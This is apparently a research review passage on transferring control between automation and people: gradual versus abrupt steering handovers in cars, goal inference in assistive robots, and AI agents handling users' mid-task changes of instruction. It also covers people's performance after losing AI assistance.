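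Halving the driver's input is a plausible cause of the worst result, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor deceleration rather than a slow reaction. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 7.7 m. If the driver asks for 8 m/s² but the recorded driver is not braking at that point on the route, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 15.4 m.

They also suggest that shared control overloads some drivers mentally, and recommend training, but the evidence for this is thin. They sorted the 32 drivers by how their smallest time to collision in urgent takeovers changed with shared control. It rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, stayed about the same for five, and fell for one. The finding that people who did worse felt a higher workload is therefore based on one driver, a 22-year-old man. The several crashes are also hard to reconcile with only one driver doing clearly worse, unless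 the others came just as close to crashing by hand or averaging over takeovers hid the difference.

### Comparing a fade with a switch

*Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars* comes closest to a direct test with an obstacle in the way. *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars* describes a simulator experiment, on straight roads and in bends, with four ways of dealing with it:

- The automation gradually reduced its steering to a shared level and gradually resumed full control after the obstacle.
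- The automation gradually gave up all control to the driver.
- The automation switched off instantly.
- The automation stayed on, and the driver had to overpower it.

Drivers steered better with the two gradual versions than with the instant switch or the override, and they also rated the experience more highly. The override's weaker results suggest that leaving the driver free to push harder is not enough. A system should also reduce its own force when the driver is meant to steer.

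In the real-car trial by Lv and colleagues, drivers took 4.4 seconds on average to reach stable steering with the adaptive rule and about 8 seconds with the fixed-rate fade, in both a gentle bend and a lane change. Steering torque and wheel angle also varied less between drivers with the adaptive rule.

The experiment was designed to compare a fade adapted to the driver with a fixed one, and the adapted fade did better. The result may also be evidence about gradual and abrupt transfer, because the fixed fade may have been nearly an instant switch. It ran at 2.5 N·m per second, and the drivers applied only 0.9 N·m on average in the bend. If the automation had been applying a similar torque, the fade would have ended in less than 0.4 seconds.

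The 4.4 and 8 seconds are the times drivers took to pass the torque test described earlier, not takeover times in the usual sense. The adaptive system had an advantage on this measure because it continually guided drivers towards the required torque.

| Study | Task and urgency | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoda and colleagues | Transfer in a bend | Shared control or none | Steadier wheel and car with sharing |
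| Van Dintel | Stopped car, 5 or 7 s, driver playing a game | Step down to partial steering help, or instant switch | Clear path sooner with sharing, but a smaller gap and more opposing torque at 5 s |
| Morales-Alvarez and colleagues | Fallen boxes, 4.5 s, various distractions | Guidance along the right path, or none | 28 collisions instead of 68, out of 92 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Car ahead brakes hard, at the request or 1 s later | Fixed half share, or full control | Longer time to collision for most, but some crashes when urgent |
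| *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars* | Obstacle on straights and in bends | Gradual transfer, instant switch or override | Better steering and ratings with gradual transfer |
| Lv and colleagues | Bend or lane change at 36 km/h, no emergency | Adaptive transfer or fixed-rate fade | Stable steering after 4.4 s instead of 8 s |

In calm handovers, the results fairly consistently favour a gradual transfer. In urgent ones, most of the benefit comes from assistance that guides towards the right place and stays on long enough to get there, rather than from the fading itself. A design that copied only the fade could therefore lose most of that benefit.

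### When the guidance has the wrong path

Automation that has not detected a stopped car steers straight at it, and fading the automation out slowly prolongs the push in the wrong direction. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a winding road with ten obstacles on its centre line. Each obstacle came into view 40 m ahead, four seconds before the vehicle would reach it. In every run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others to the automation, and the participants knew this could happen.

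The drivers tried three ways of sharing control with the automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both acted on the wheel all the time. In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. In "Active Safety", the driver steered, and the automation took over the steering if it predicted a collision.

| Arrangement | Hits when both could detect the obstacle | Hits when the driver could not see it | Hits when the automation could not detect it |
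|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers almost always avoided it, whether they had to overpower the motor or press the button. There were two hits with one method and one with the other, too few to rank them. Drivers moved aside slightly earlier with shared control. On average they were a metre off the centre line 9.7 m before the middle of the obstacle, compared with 8.3 m with the button, a difference of 0.14 seconds at that speed. Active Safety had no hits here because the person was already driving and the automation, which had not detected the obstacle, did not intervene.

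The 19 hits in the middle column are a reason for caution about abrupt transfers in the other direction, from driver to automation. The automation had detected the obstacles and had enough torque to take the wheel from the driver, yet the vehicle hit more than a quarter of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that drivers may be unprepared to give up control. A driver who sees an empty road may well resist a wheel that suddenly turns by itself.

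The reassuring result for wrong guidance applies to favourable conditions. The drivers were watching the road, held the wheel throughout and expected the automation to miss things. They had no film or game to distract them and received no takeover request. The automation also recalculated its path every 0.3 seconds from the current steering angle, so it adapted to the driver. A system that kept to its old path would have been harder to overrule.

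In 2026, George and colleagues compared shared and traded control and found no clear difference in conflict. Their participants repeatedly overtook into the lane of oncoming traffic, where conflict matters a great deal, but they were steering throughout and no request interrupted them.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which drivers will need help. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* models a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to looming objects, and acts after a delay. The model updates its estimate of these limits with each steering and pedal input in the first seconds after a handover. In tests with 41 people, it detected dangerous takeovers earlier, and detected more of them, than versions that did not adapt. A car could use these predictions to keep assisting a struggling driver and withdraw assistance sooner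 from a capable one. This might address the variation that Zhou and colleagues found, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether a gradual handover based on the predictions works better.

A decisive trial would cross two handover methods with two kinds of guidance. Drivers absorbed in a film would get an urgent request to take over, and the automation would either fade its steering over several seconds or release it at the driver's first input. In most takeovers the guidance would lead round the obstacle. In the rest, chosen at random, it would hold the blocked lane or steer towards the side where another car was approaching. Nobody should tell drivers beforehand which guidance to expect or which way to swerve. A third group, whose cars complete the manoeuvre themselves, would show whether handing over was worthwhile at all.

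The trial would have to be large to compare collisions directly. If the true rates were those of the Delft experiment, 4 in 300 and 1 in 300, researchers would need about 1,300 takeovers with each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to test right and wrong guidance separately. They could use fewer if they measured the gap to the obstacle and the opposing torque instead, provided they started measuring at the request and not when the controller detects a lane change. Drivers also become faster and more suspicious with repeated takeovers, so it would be worth analysing each driver's first encounter with wrong guidance separately.

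## Whether the assistance can tell that the goal has changed

If a driver has just decided to pull in behind a stopped car, assistance that guides them around it doesn't help. How useful it is to keep or gradually reduce assistance therefore depends on whose goal has changed and how soon the automation detects the change.

A car can always detect whether the driver or the system started the transition. This is useful because a driver who takes the wheel unasked has a reason, while one who responds to a takeover request may have no plan yet. Working out what the driver now wants is much harder, and most research on that comes from robotics.

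### Drivers who take over unasked

In the 2020 experiment by Maggi and colleagues, 16 people each made 12 trips in a portable simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at 70 mph for five minutes while the participant searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either a recorded voice asked the participant to take over, or the participant did so unprompted after completing 280 searches. Taking over meant holding the wheel and pressing a button. Cruise control continued to manage the speed, so only the steering changed hands, in one of four ways:

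- The driver got full control of the steering immediately.
- Strong lane keeping continued for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, and then the driver got full control.
- The same lane keeping was followed by a force that resisted steering towards a car in the blind spot.
- Weaker lane-departure assistance was followed by the same blind-spot force.

| Average | Driver started the transition | Car asked |
|---|---|---|
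| Time to request control | 9.51 s | 4.98 s |
| Steering effort with strong lane keeping | 146 N·m/s | 100 N·m/s |
| Steering effort with weak or no guidance | 92 N·m/s | 87 N·m/s |

Drivers took almost twice as long to request control when they started the transition themselves as when the car asked, counting from when they stopped searching for arrows. The slowest 5% took more than 33 seconds, compared with 8 seconds when the car asked. Drivers who started the transition also kept their hands on the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button. Maggi and colleagues suggest that these drivers were checking the traffic and their own readiness, under no time pressure.

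These drivers then put 46% more effort into steering against strong lane keeping than drivers who had responded to a request. With weak or no guidance, the two groups hardly differed. Maggi and colleagues conclude that the automation should keep a large share of authority only when it has requested the takeover. Drivers who had received a request tended to let the car steer, and guidance compensated while they were not yet engaged. But it also had a drawback for them. When strong lane keeping was followed directly by full manual control, half of the participants later wandered more in their lane, possibly because they had thought the car was still in control.

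The evidence that strong guidance harms drivers who take over unasked is weaker than Maggi and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They write that it reduced both performance and comfort, but comfort ratings did not differ significantly by who started the transition (6.4 and 6.7 out of 10). The clearest finding is that drivers who took over unasked worked harder, but they also made fewer steering corrections later on.

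The experiment was small, and the simulator had a single screen and a gaming steering wheel. The difference in time was barely statistically significant and did not appear in a later experiment. Maggi (2022), in *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*, tested 18 people in a full-size car cab inside a projection dome. They took 5.94 seconds on average to request control, with no significant difference between the two kinds of takeover.

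The difference in steering reappeared in this experiment, in which the guidance pulsed on and off for ten seconds after the driver requested control. Drivers who had started the transition steered with a steady effort of about 50 N·m/s. Those who had responded to a request dropped to about 35 N·m/s between 1.5 and 6 seconds, and caught up only towards the end. Even so, across the experiments in the thesis, Maggi found that drivers could cope with a lane change only after about ten seconds, whoever had started the transition.

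A larger study, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024), recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people and separated those people chose from those the car required. Doing other tasks during automated driving made chosen takeovers more mentally demanding and slowed reactions in required ones. Experience with automated vehicles reduced mental demand only in chosen takeovers. Ansar and Farooq could measure reaction time only when the car had issued a request, because chosen takeovers have no signal to time from. They say researchers have largely neglected chosen takeovers.

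None of this shows what happens when a driver's goal changes. The Leeds drivers took over because a counter had reached zero, and they still wanted to stay in the same lane until a message told them to leave it. They pushed against the guidance even though it was taking them where they wanted to go. A driver heading for an exit would probably have to push harder, because the lane keeping would be steering to stay in the lane.

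The results suggest a simple rule that doesn't require the car to guess where the driver is going. If the driver takes over unasked, the car could quickly release the steering and keep only its collision protection. If the car asked the driver to take over, it could keep guiding the steering for longer. The rule fails when a driver changes plans without taking over, because the car then gets no signal.

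### Inferring a goal from actions

Robotics researchers have studied goal inference mainly for people who cannot move their arms well and use a joystick to control a robot arm. A joystick moves in two directions at most, while the arm has six or seven joints, so picking up a cup is slow. In shared autonomy, the robot estimates which object the person wants and helps move the arm there.

A common method starts with a list of possible goals and gives each a probability. These probabilities are called the robot's belief. Each time the person moves the joystick, the robot updates the belief using Bayes' rule:

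$$P(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \propto P(u_t \mid g)\,P(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_{t-1})$$

Here *g* is a goal and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the person's latest action. The first factor on the right is the probability that somebody pursuing *g* would take that action. It is high for actions that bring the arm closer to *g*, though it allows for some clumsiness. The robot then chooses the movement that is best on average over the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

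Suppose a cup stands on the left and a plate on the right. Each push to the left makes the cup more likely to be the goal, and the robot soon does most of the reaching. The person can then relax, which is the purpose of the method. This becomes a problem if the person decides halfway that they want the plate.

### Why the belief lags behind the person

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, examine this method as if it were a machine that the person has to operate. They take the logarithm of the belief, which turns multiplication into addition. For two goals, let *L* be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the old one. Each action then changes it by

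$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(u_t \mid \text{old goal})}{P(u_t \mid \text{new goal})}$$

Engineers call such a system a pure integrator because it adds up all its input and discards none. If a person keeps pushing towards the cup, the robot's confidence in the cup grows without limit. To change the robot's estimate, the person then has to supply as much evidence for the plate as they did for the cup.

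Suppose each action favours the goal the person is pursuing by 4 to 1. After ten actions towards the cup, the odds are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,050,000 to 1, and ten actions towards the plate only bring them back to even. After a hundred actions towards the cup, it would take a hundred towards the plate. The lag is therefore longest when the person has pursued the old goal for a long time, as a driver does on a motorway.

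The original method assumes that people never change their goals, and relaxing this assumption removes most of the lag. Suppose the robot allows a 1% chance that the goal changes before each action. If the old goal had probability *p*, its probability becomes 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) before the usual update. The odds in favour of the cup can then never exceed about 297 to 1, however long the person pursues it. From that maximum, one action towards the plate reduces the odds to 19 to 1, a second to 3.9 to 1 and a third to 0.94 to 1, which makes the plate slightly more likely.

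Faster detection produces more false alarms. If actions favour the right goal by 4 to 1, one action in five mistakenly points to the wrong goal. Sometimes a person who still wants the cup will make three such mistakes in a row, and the robot will wrongly infer a change. The table shows the trade-off for different assumptions about how often goals change. The last column treats mistakes as independent of one another.

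| Assumed chance of a change per action | Odds after ten actions for the old goal | Opposite actions needed to cancel them | Average number of actions before that many mistakes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050,000 to 1 | 10 | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 2,990 to 1 | 5 | 3,900 |
| 1% | 297 to 1 | 3 | 155 |
| 10% | 27 to 1 | 2 | 30 |

If people change their goals once in 1,000 actions, a robot that assumes a 1% chance of change at each action will raise at least six false alarms for each real change. The true number would be somewhat higher, because other mixtures of right and wrong actions can also lead the robot to conclude wrongly that the goal has changed. People also make mistakes while pursuing their new goal, which delays detection. No assumed rate eliminates both false alarms and late detection, and the best rate depends on which does more harm.

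In practice, a robot may also count the same evidence several times. If it reads the joystick ten times a second, someone who holds the stick to the left for one second has made one decision, but the robot may count it as ten actions. Its belief about the goal can then become extreme very quickly.

Aronson and Short instead propose gradually discounting old evidence. The robot multiplies *L* by a number *k* between 0 and 1 before adding each new piece of evidence. With *k* = 0.8 in the cup example, the odds stay below 1,024 to 1, and after ten actions that favor the old goal, three opposite actions are enough. They also suggest having the robot respond to both the person's input and changes in it. They did not test either idea on people.

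*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) combines two measures of how well a person's commands match each goal. The first compares the last six commands with the movements the robot would make, so it is steady but responds slowly to a new goal. The second uses only the direction of the latest command, so it responds quickly but is sensitive to noise. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off between them.

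### Controls that can no longer express the new goal

Sometimes a person has no way to show the robot that the goal has changed. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* by Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), the meaning of a joystick movement depends on how confident the robot is. While the robot is unsure which of two coffee cups the person wants, left and right select a cup. Once it is confident, left and right adjust the grip on that cup, from the top to the side. This lets a simple joystick control a complicated arm, but a person who then wants the other cup may be unable to steer the arm to it.

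The robot learns these meanings from demonstrations, by minimising the error *e* between the movements it produces and those it was shown. Jeon and colleagues add a second term to what the robot minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g)$$

Here *p*(*g*) reflects the share of possible joystick inputs that move the arm towards goal *g*, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The sum is 0 if every input leads to the same cup and falls to its lowest value, −0.69, if half lead to each. Training therefore favours controls that always leave some way to reach the other goal.

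Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated users who moved towards one cup for a while and then switched to the other. Users who switched late could escape from the first cup only with the extra term. A later study, in which ten students used the arm to cut tofu and dip marshmallows, did not test a change of mind. The simulated users also responded almost perfectly as soon as they had switched, whereas a real person might first spend several seconds working out why the joystick had stopped doing what they expected.

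Drivers are unlikely to meet this problem in the same form, because one direction of the steering wheel always means "left". But if a car interprets small steering movements as requests to shift slightly within the lane, a driver who wants to change lanes could similarly be unable to do so by steering gently.

### Noticing that the old goal no longer fits

Many actions fit the old goal and the new one equally well. Somebody chopping fruit might be making a smoothie or a parfait, and a driver in the right-hand lane of a French motorway might be passing the next exit or taking it. However good its inference, the assistance cannot detect a change of goal until the person does something that fits one goal better than the other. This delay often does no harm, because the same assistance suits both goals until they call for different actions.

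In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) designed a kitchen robot that looks for the point where a person switches from one recipe to another. The robot has many sequences of steps for each of 30 recipes. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each could belong to a single recipe. If none can, it infers that the person has switched. It then looks for earlier steps that would still be useful, starting with those common to many recipes, and works out which new recipes they might fit.

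The robot also tries to make the person's actions more informative. The two take turns and no step can happen twice, so when the robot does steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a common ingredient, it leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another and repeated the tests three times. They compared their robot with one that used Jain and Argall's 2018 method, which updates its belief in the way described above and allows for changes of goal. The new robot settled on the correct second recipe sooner, and it and the simulated person wasted fewer steps, even when the person made a mistake on 10% of steps. The comparison does not show that every Bayesian method would do worse, because the one tested used only a short history of actions.

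In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The older method had trouble until the last step. The researcher knew what the robot was looking for and deliberately took the same revealing action both times, so the demonstration shows only that the method can run on a real robot.

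The setting suits the method very well because it has a complete list of recipes, clearly separate steps and turns that nobody can skip. The robot needs 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which is too slow for steering a car. The measures also do not separate false alarms from late detections, although the two have quite different consequences for a driver.

### Goals that are not on the list

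All of these methods fail if the new goal is missing from the robot's list. Aronson and Short show how badly in a simple case, where the arm moves through open space and the person's input affects only the robot's belief. The outcome depends on the region that a rubber band stretched around all the listed goals would enclose. If the arm starts outside this region, the robot will bring it inside whatever the person does, and the person can never get it out again. Inside the region, the person can move the arm to any point, but only by changing the probabilities the robot assigns to the goals, which Aronson and Short compare with controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

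A car's assistance system, for example, might include every exit among its possible goals but not the field entrance where a sick passenger wants to stop. With most systems, a determined person can still reach a goal that isn't included, because the system adds the person's own command to the robot's.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the list of likely goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning the plate. The model works from a description of the scene and of what the person has already done, and revises the list as the scene changes. Meanwhile, the robot compares the person's joystick movements, averaged over one second, with the movements it would make for each goal.

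Several features limit the damage when the inference is wrong:

- No goal can have a probability above 0.95, so the robot never becomes almost certain.
- The robot helps only when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8.
- Its share of control is then only 10%. If it pushes directly against an equally strong command from the person, 80% of the person's command still gets through.
- If the person's input points away from the movements for every listed goal, the robot stops helping and the person has full control. The language model then takes account of this when it proposes new goals.

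With two goals and actions that each shift the odds by a factor of 4, as in the earlier example, a limit of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Two actions towards the other goal reduce the odds to about 1.2 to 1, well below the level at which the robot helps. The robot would therefore stop pulling towards the old goal before it had identified the new one.

That order of events helps in choosing between the three options, because it is easier to detect that a person no longer wants the old goal than to identify the new one. A car could similarly stop pulling towards the lane centre when the driver steers firmly away from it, without identifying whether the driver is heading for the exit, the hard shoulder or the next lane.

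Twelve people tested Fu and colleagues' robot on household tasks, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives. They finished about as quickly as with the joystick alone but spent less time operating the joystick. Some complained that a competing system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." The experimenters set the tasks and participants moved from one to the next as planned, so the robot had to keep up with a sequence of goals, which is easier than noticing that somebody has abandoned one halfway.

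### Letting the person see the guess

A person can correct a wrong inference sooner if they know about it. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), users often cannot tell that a robot has misunderstood them until its movement clearly departs from what they want, and by then they need to make a large correction. They also cannot tell when the robot has understood them, so they keep working the joystick unnecessarily. The paper proposes that the robot exaggerate its movement towards the goal it has inferred, so that the user can see that goal early.

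Exaggerated movements are less suitable for a car, where a swerve towards an exit would alarm other drivers. The car could instead display the route it has inferred, or ask the driver. A spoken instruction or an indicator gives far more evidence of the driver's goal than a tug on the wheel. Inference matters most when the person is too busy to say anything or does not realise that the automation needs to be told.

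Inferring a goal and deciding how to help are separate problems, though many robots use one program for both. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system that only estimates which object a person is likely to grasp and leaves the assistance to other software. Designers could test such an estimate once and then compare suspending, reducing and keeping assistance in response to the same evidence.

### Testing with real changes of mind

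People sometimes change goals under pressure from the robot. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants chose which of two bottles a robot arm should clear first, and the experimenters then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. One version of the robot moved towards that bottle but gave way if the person insisted. Its estimate of the person's goal allowed for a switch to the robot's goal, with a probability estimated from how the person responded.

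In the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people using the insistent robot went for the robot's bottle. With the compliant version, which followed the person, 2 of 17 people switched to it at some point. All but one of those who switched with the insistent robot gave reasons connected with its behaviour. Participants did not trust the insistent version significantly less than the compliant one, and they trusted it more than a third version, which ignored them.

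This result complicates any test of goal inference. If the robot pulls towards the cup and the person stops resisting, the robot's estimated probability that the cup is the goal will rise and the inference will appear correct, though the person may only have given up. Similarly, a driver who misses an exit because the lane keeping felt too strong would appear to have wanted to stay on the motorway.

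Researchers need error rates and delays for real people who have a real reason to change their minds, which none of the experiments above provides. An experimenter could supply the reason at a known moment, for instance by telling participants through an earpiece that the reward for reaching one exit has dropped and the reward for another has risen. Participants would still decide whether to switch, and would say afterwards what they had wanted and when. The experimenter would record how often the system missed a change, how often it inferred one that had not happened, and how long it kept pulling towards the old goal after the routes to the old and new goals required different actions.

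Most trips in such a trial should contain no change of goal, because in everyday use people usually still want what they wanted a minute ago. Suppose the system checks once a minute, detects 95% of changes and wrongly reports a change in 5% of the other minutes. If a driver changes plans in one minute out of 100, only 16% of the system's reports will be correct. If it gave no false alarms in 30 hours of driving without a change, that would show, with 95% confidence, that false alarms occur less than once in ten hours on average. Researchers could use the same trips to compare inference with simpler signals, such as the indicator, a spoken command and the driver taking the wheel unasked.

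## AI assistants and software agents

A user can tell an AI assistant about a change of plan by typing it, whereas a driver has to tug the wheel or switch on the indicator. This removes much of the difficulty of inferring the user's goal. The assistant still has to act on all of the new instruction and deal with work it has already done for the old one.

Both problems are most serious for software agents, in which a language model carries out a task by clicking, typing and running commands. If the user changes the request after an agent has filled in half a form, some of its entries are now wrong.

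### Changing an instruction halfway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management pages. For each task, a language model wrote a faulty first request and a later message that repaired it, and the researchers checked the messages by hand. The later message was an addition that supplied a missing detail, a revision that corrected a wrong one, or a retraction that removed a condition the user no longer wanted. Each agent first worked through the faulty request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run, delivered the later message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue.

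| Share of tasks completed | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without the message | 13% | 2% | 30% |

The agents made some use of the message, since Opus almost never succeeded on a wrong request that nobody corrected. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, and further actions achieved little. After revisions, Opus used an average of 7.2 actions on tasks it completed only with the correction, and 17.8 on tasks it failed with or without it. A user who sees no progress after about ten actions may therefore be better off stopping the agent than waiting.

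An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland instead. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, so the final comparison was for the wrong journey. This resembles the crash of Flight 965, where the crew had accepted a new runway but the computer still held the old route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

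Opus handled late interruptions better than early ones, even though more of the work by then belonged to the old request. It completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through a run and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late messages, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

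None of these agents got the complete request at the start, so the experiment does not show how much the interruption itself lowered their performance. A paper with almost the same title, *When Users Change Their Minds* by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), compares complete requests with changing ones. Eight models received 125 tasks, either as one complete request or as a conversation in which the user replaced some details and withdrew others. The models fully solved 58 to 64% of the tasks given as one request, 29 to 45% after conversations with few changes, and 18 to 26% after conversations with many.

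Models can do worse in long conversations even when nothing changes, so the researchers also tested equally long ones in which the user only confirmed the original request. The average score was 0.73 in these conversations, compared with 0.78 for a single request and 0.47 for conversations with changes, so most of the drop came from the changes. In the hardest conversations, the user could discard up to five values for each detail, more than most users would.

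A separate program that kept a list of the current requirements raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47 on conversations of medium difficulty. Supplying a correct list raised it to 0.55, still well short of 0.78. The old conversation stayed in the model's input throughout, so even a correct list did not fully cancel the influence of the discarded goals. If the user only needs an answer, starting a new conversation with the final request is probably better than correcting the old one again. Starting over is harder when an agent has already taken an action, such as booking a train.

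Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, found a smaller loss from a single correction. They gave fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 24 tasks such as rebooking a journey or matching invoices. Each model did every task once with the right information from the start and once with an explicit correction partway through. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 succeeded only without the correction and 20 succeeded only with it, a net loss of 32 successful runs, or about 9 percentage points. Nobody repeated the runs, so some of the changes in each direction must be chance.

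### Two hands on the same code

Users also change the work directly by editing a file while an agent is working on it, which is the closest software equivalent to two parties holding one steering wheel. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested nine coding models on 200 repair tasks. When the agent reached the relevant part of the code, they changed it and included a message attributing the change to the user. The edits were plausible but wrong, and averaged seven lines.

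The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. The two best models lost the least, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5 points. But MiniMax M2.7, which had the third-highest success rate without interference, lost 13.8 points. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's faulty code was still there at the end.

Keeping that code counted as a mistake because the task had not changed. In ordinary use, however, a user's edit may be the best available evidence that the goal has changed, and an agent that overwrites it would be like a lane-keeping system that steers against a driver heading for an exit. A fairer test of shared work would include edits the agent should keep, and would score the agent on distinguishing them from edits it should overwrite, or on asking the user.

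### How often people interrupt

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message, and rejected or corrected its work afterwards in a further 45.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of its turns.

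Most of these interventions did not change the goal. When the researchers used a language model to sort the sessions by the user's behaviour, the most common type was a user with a stable goal who kept correcting details. Users who changed direction midway accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. An agent that treated every interruption as a new goal would usually be wrong. Programmers who publish their sessions are early adopters, so other users may behave differently.

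As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, or they may be setting harder tasks.

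Interruptions may become rarer as agents improve. *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections. Users would then get less practice noticing the errors that remain, a concern Bainbridge raised earlier about industrial plants.

### When the AI disappears

Someone who loses an AI assistant partway through a task is in a similar position to a driver whose automation has just switched off. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied this situation in three randomised experiments. In the first, participants solved twelve fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with every problem and its solution, so they could get the result by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone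 was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

The second experiment repeated the first with a test of ability beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
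|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could reach that cutoff by copying answers. The second experiment removed this bias, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was not statistically significant.

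Performance seemed to depend on how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The three groups had done equally well on the earlier test, but the AI users chose how to use it, so the hints may not be the reason for the better result.

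The comparison group had just spent ten minutes practising, with the correct solution shown after each mistake. A person who copies answers misses that practice. The experiments therefore show that using AI is worse preparation than doing the problems, but not that it leaves people less able than they were before. Adding a group that spends the ten minutes on something unrelated would help distinguish between these two effects. The skipping is harder to explain by missed practice alone, and Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take.

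In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a fast-moving game, steering a square around a circular window to catch moving objects worth different numbers of points. An AI planned up to three catches ahead and marked where to click next. Some players had this help for the first eight minutes and then played for eight more without it. Their scores fell when the help stopped, but only to about the level of players who had never had it.

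These players had not learned anything extra from the AI either. With 48 people in each of two groups, the experiment could have missed a small loss or gain. The result may differ from Liu and colleagues' because the game's AI only made suggestions. Players still had to watch the objects and make every move themselves, so they kept practising. Karny and colleagues add that the game depends on quick perception, and they expect more reliance on AI in tasks that call for strategy. An icon also showed when the help was off, so players were less surprised to lose it.

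Neither experiment lasted longer than about a quarter of an hour. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covered a longer period. After Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, compared with 28.4% before. The clinics did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate. The result is still worrying for any profession that uses AI on most days and expects people to manage without it on the others.

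### When the AI stays on and is wrong

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes its authors' study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. The participants reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting the important readings, or with both.

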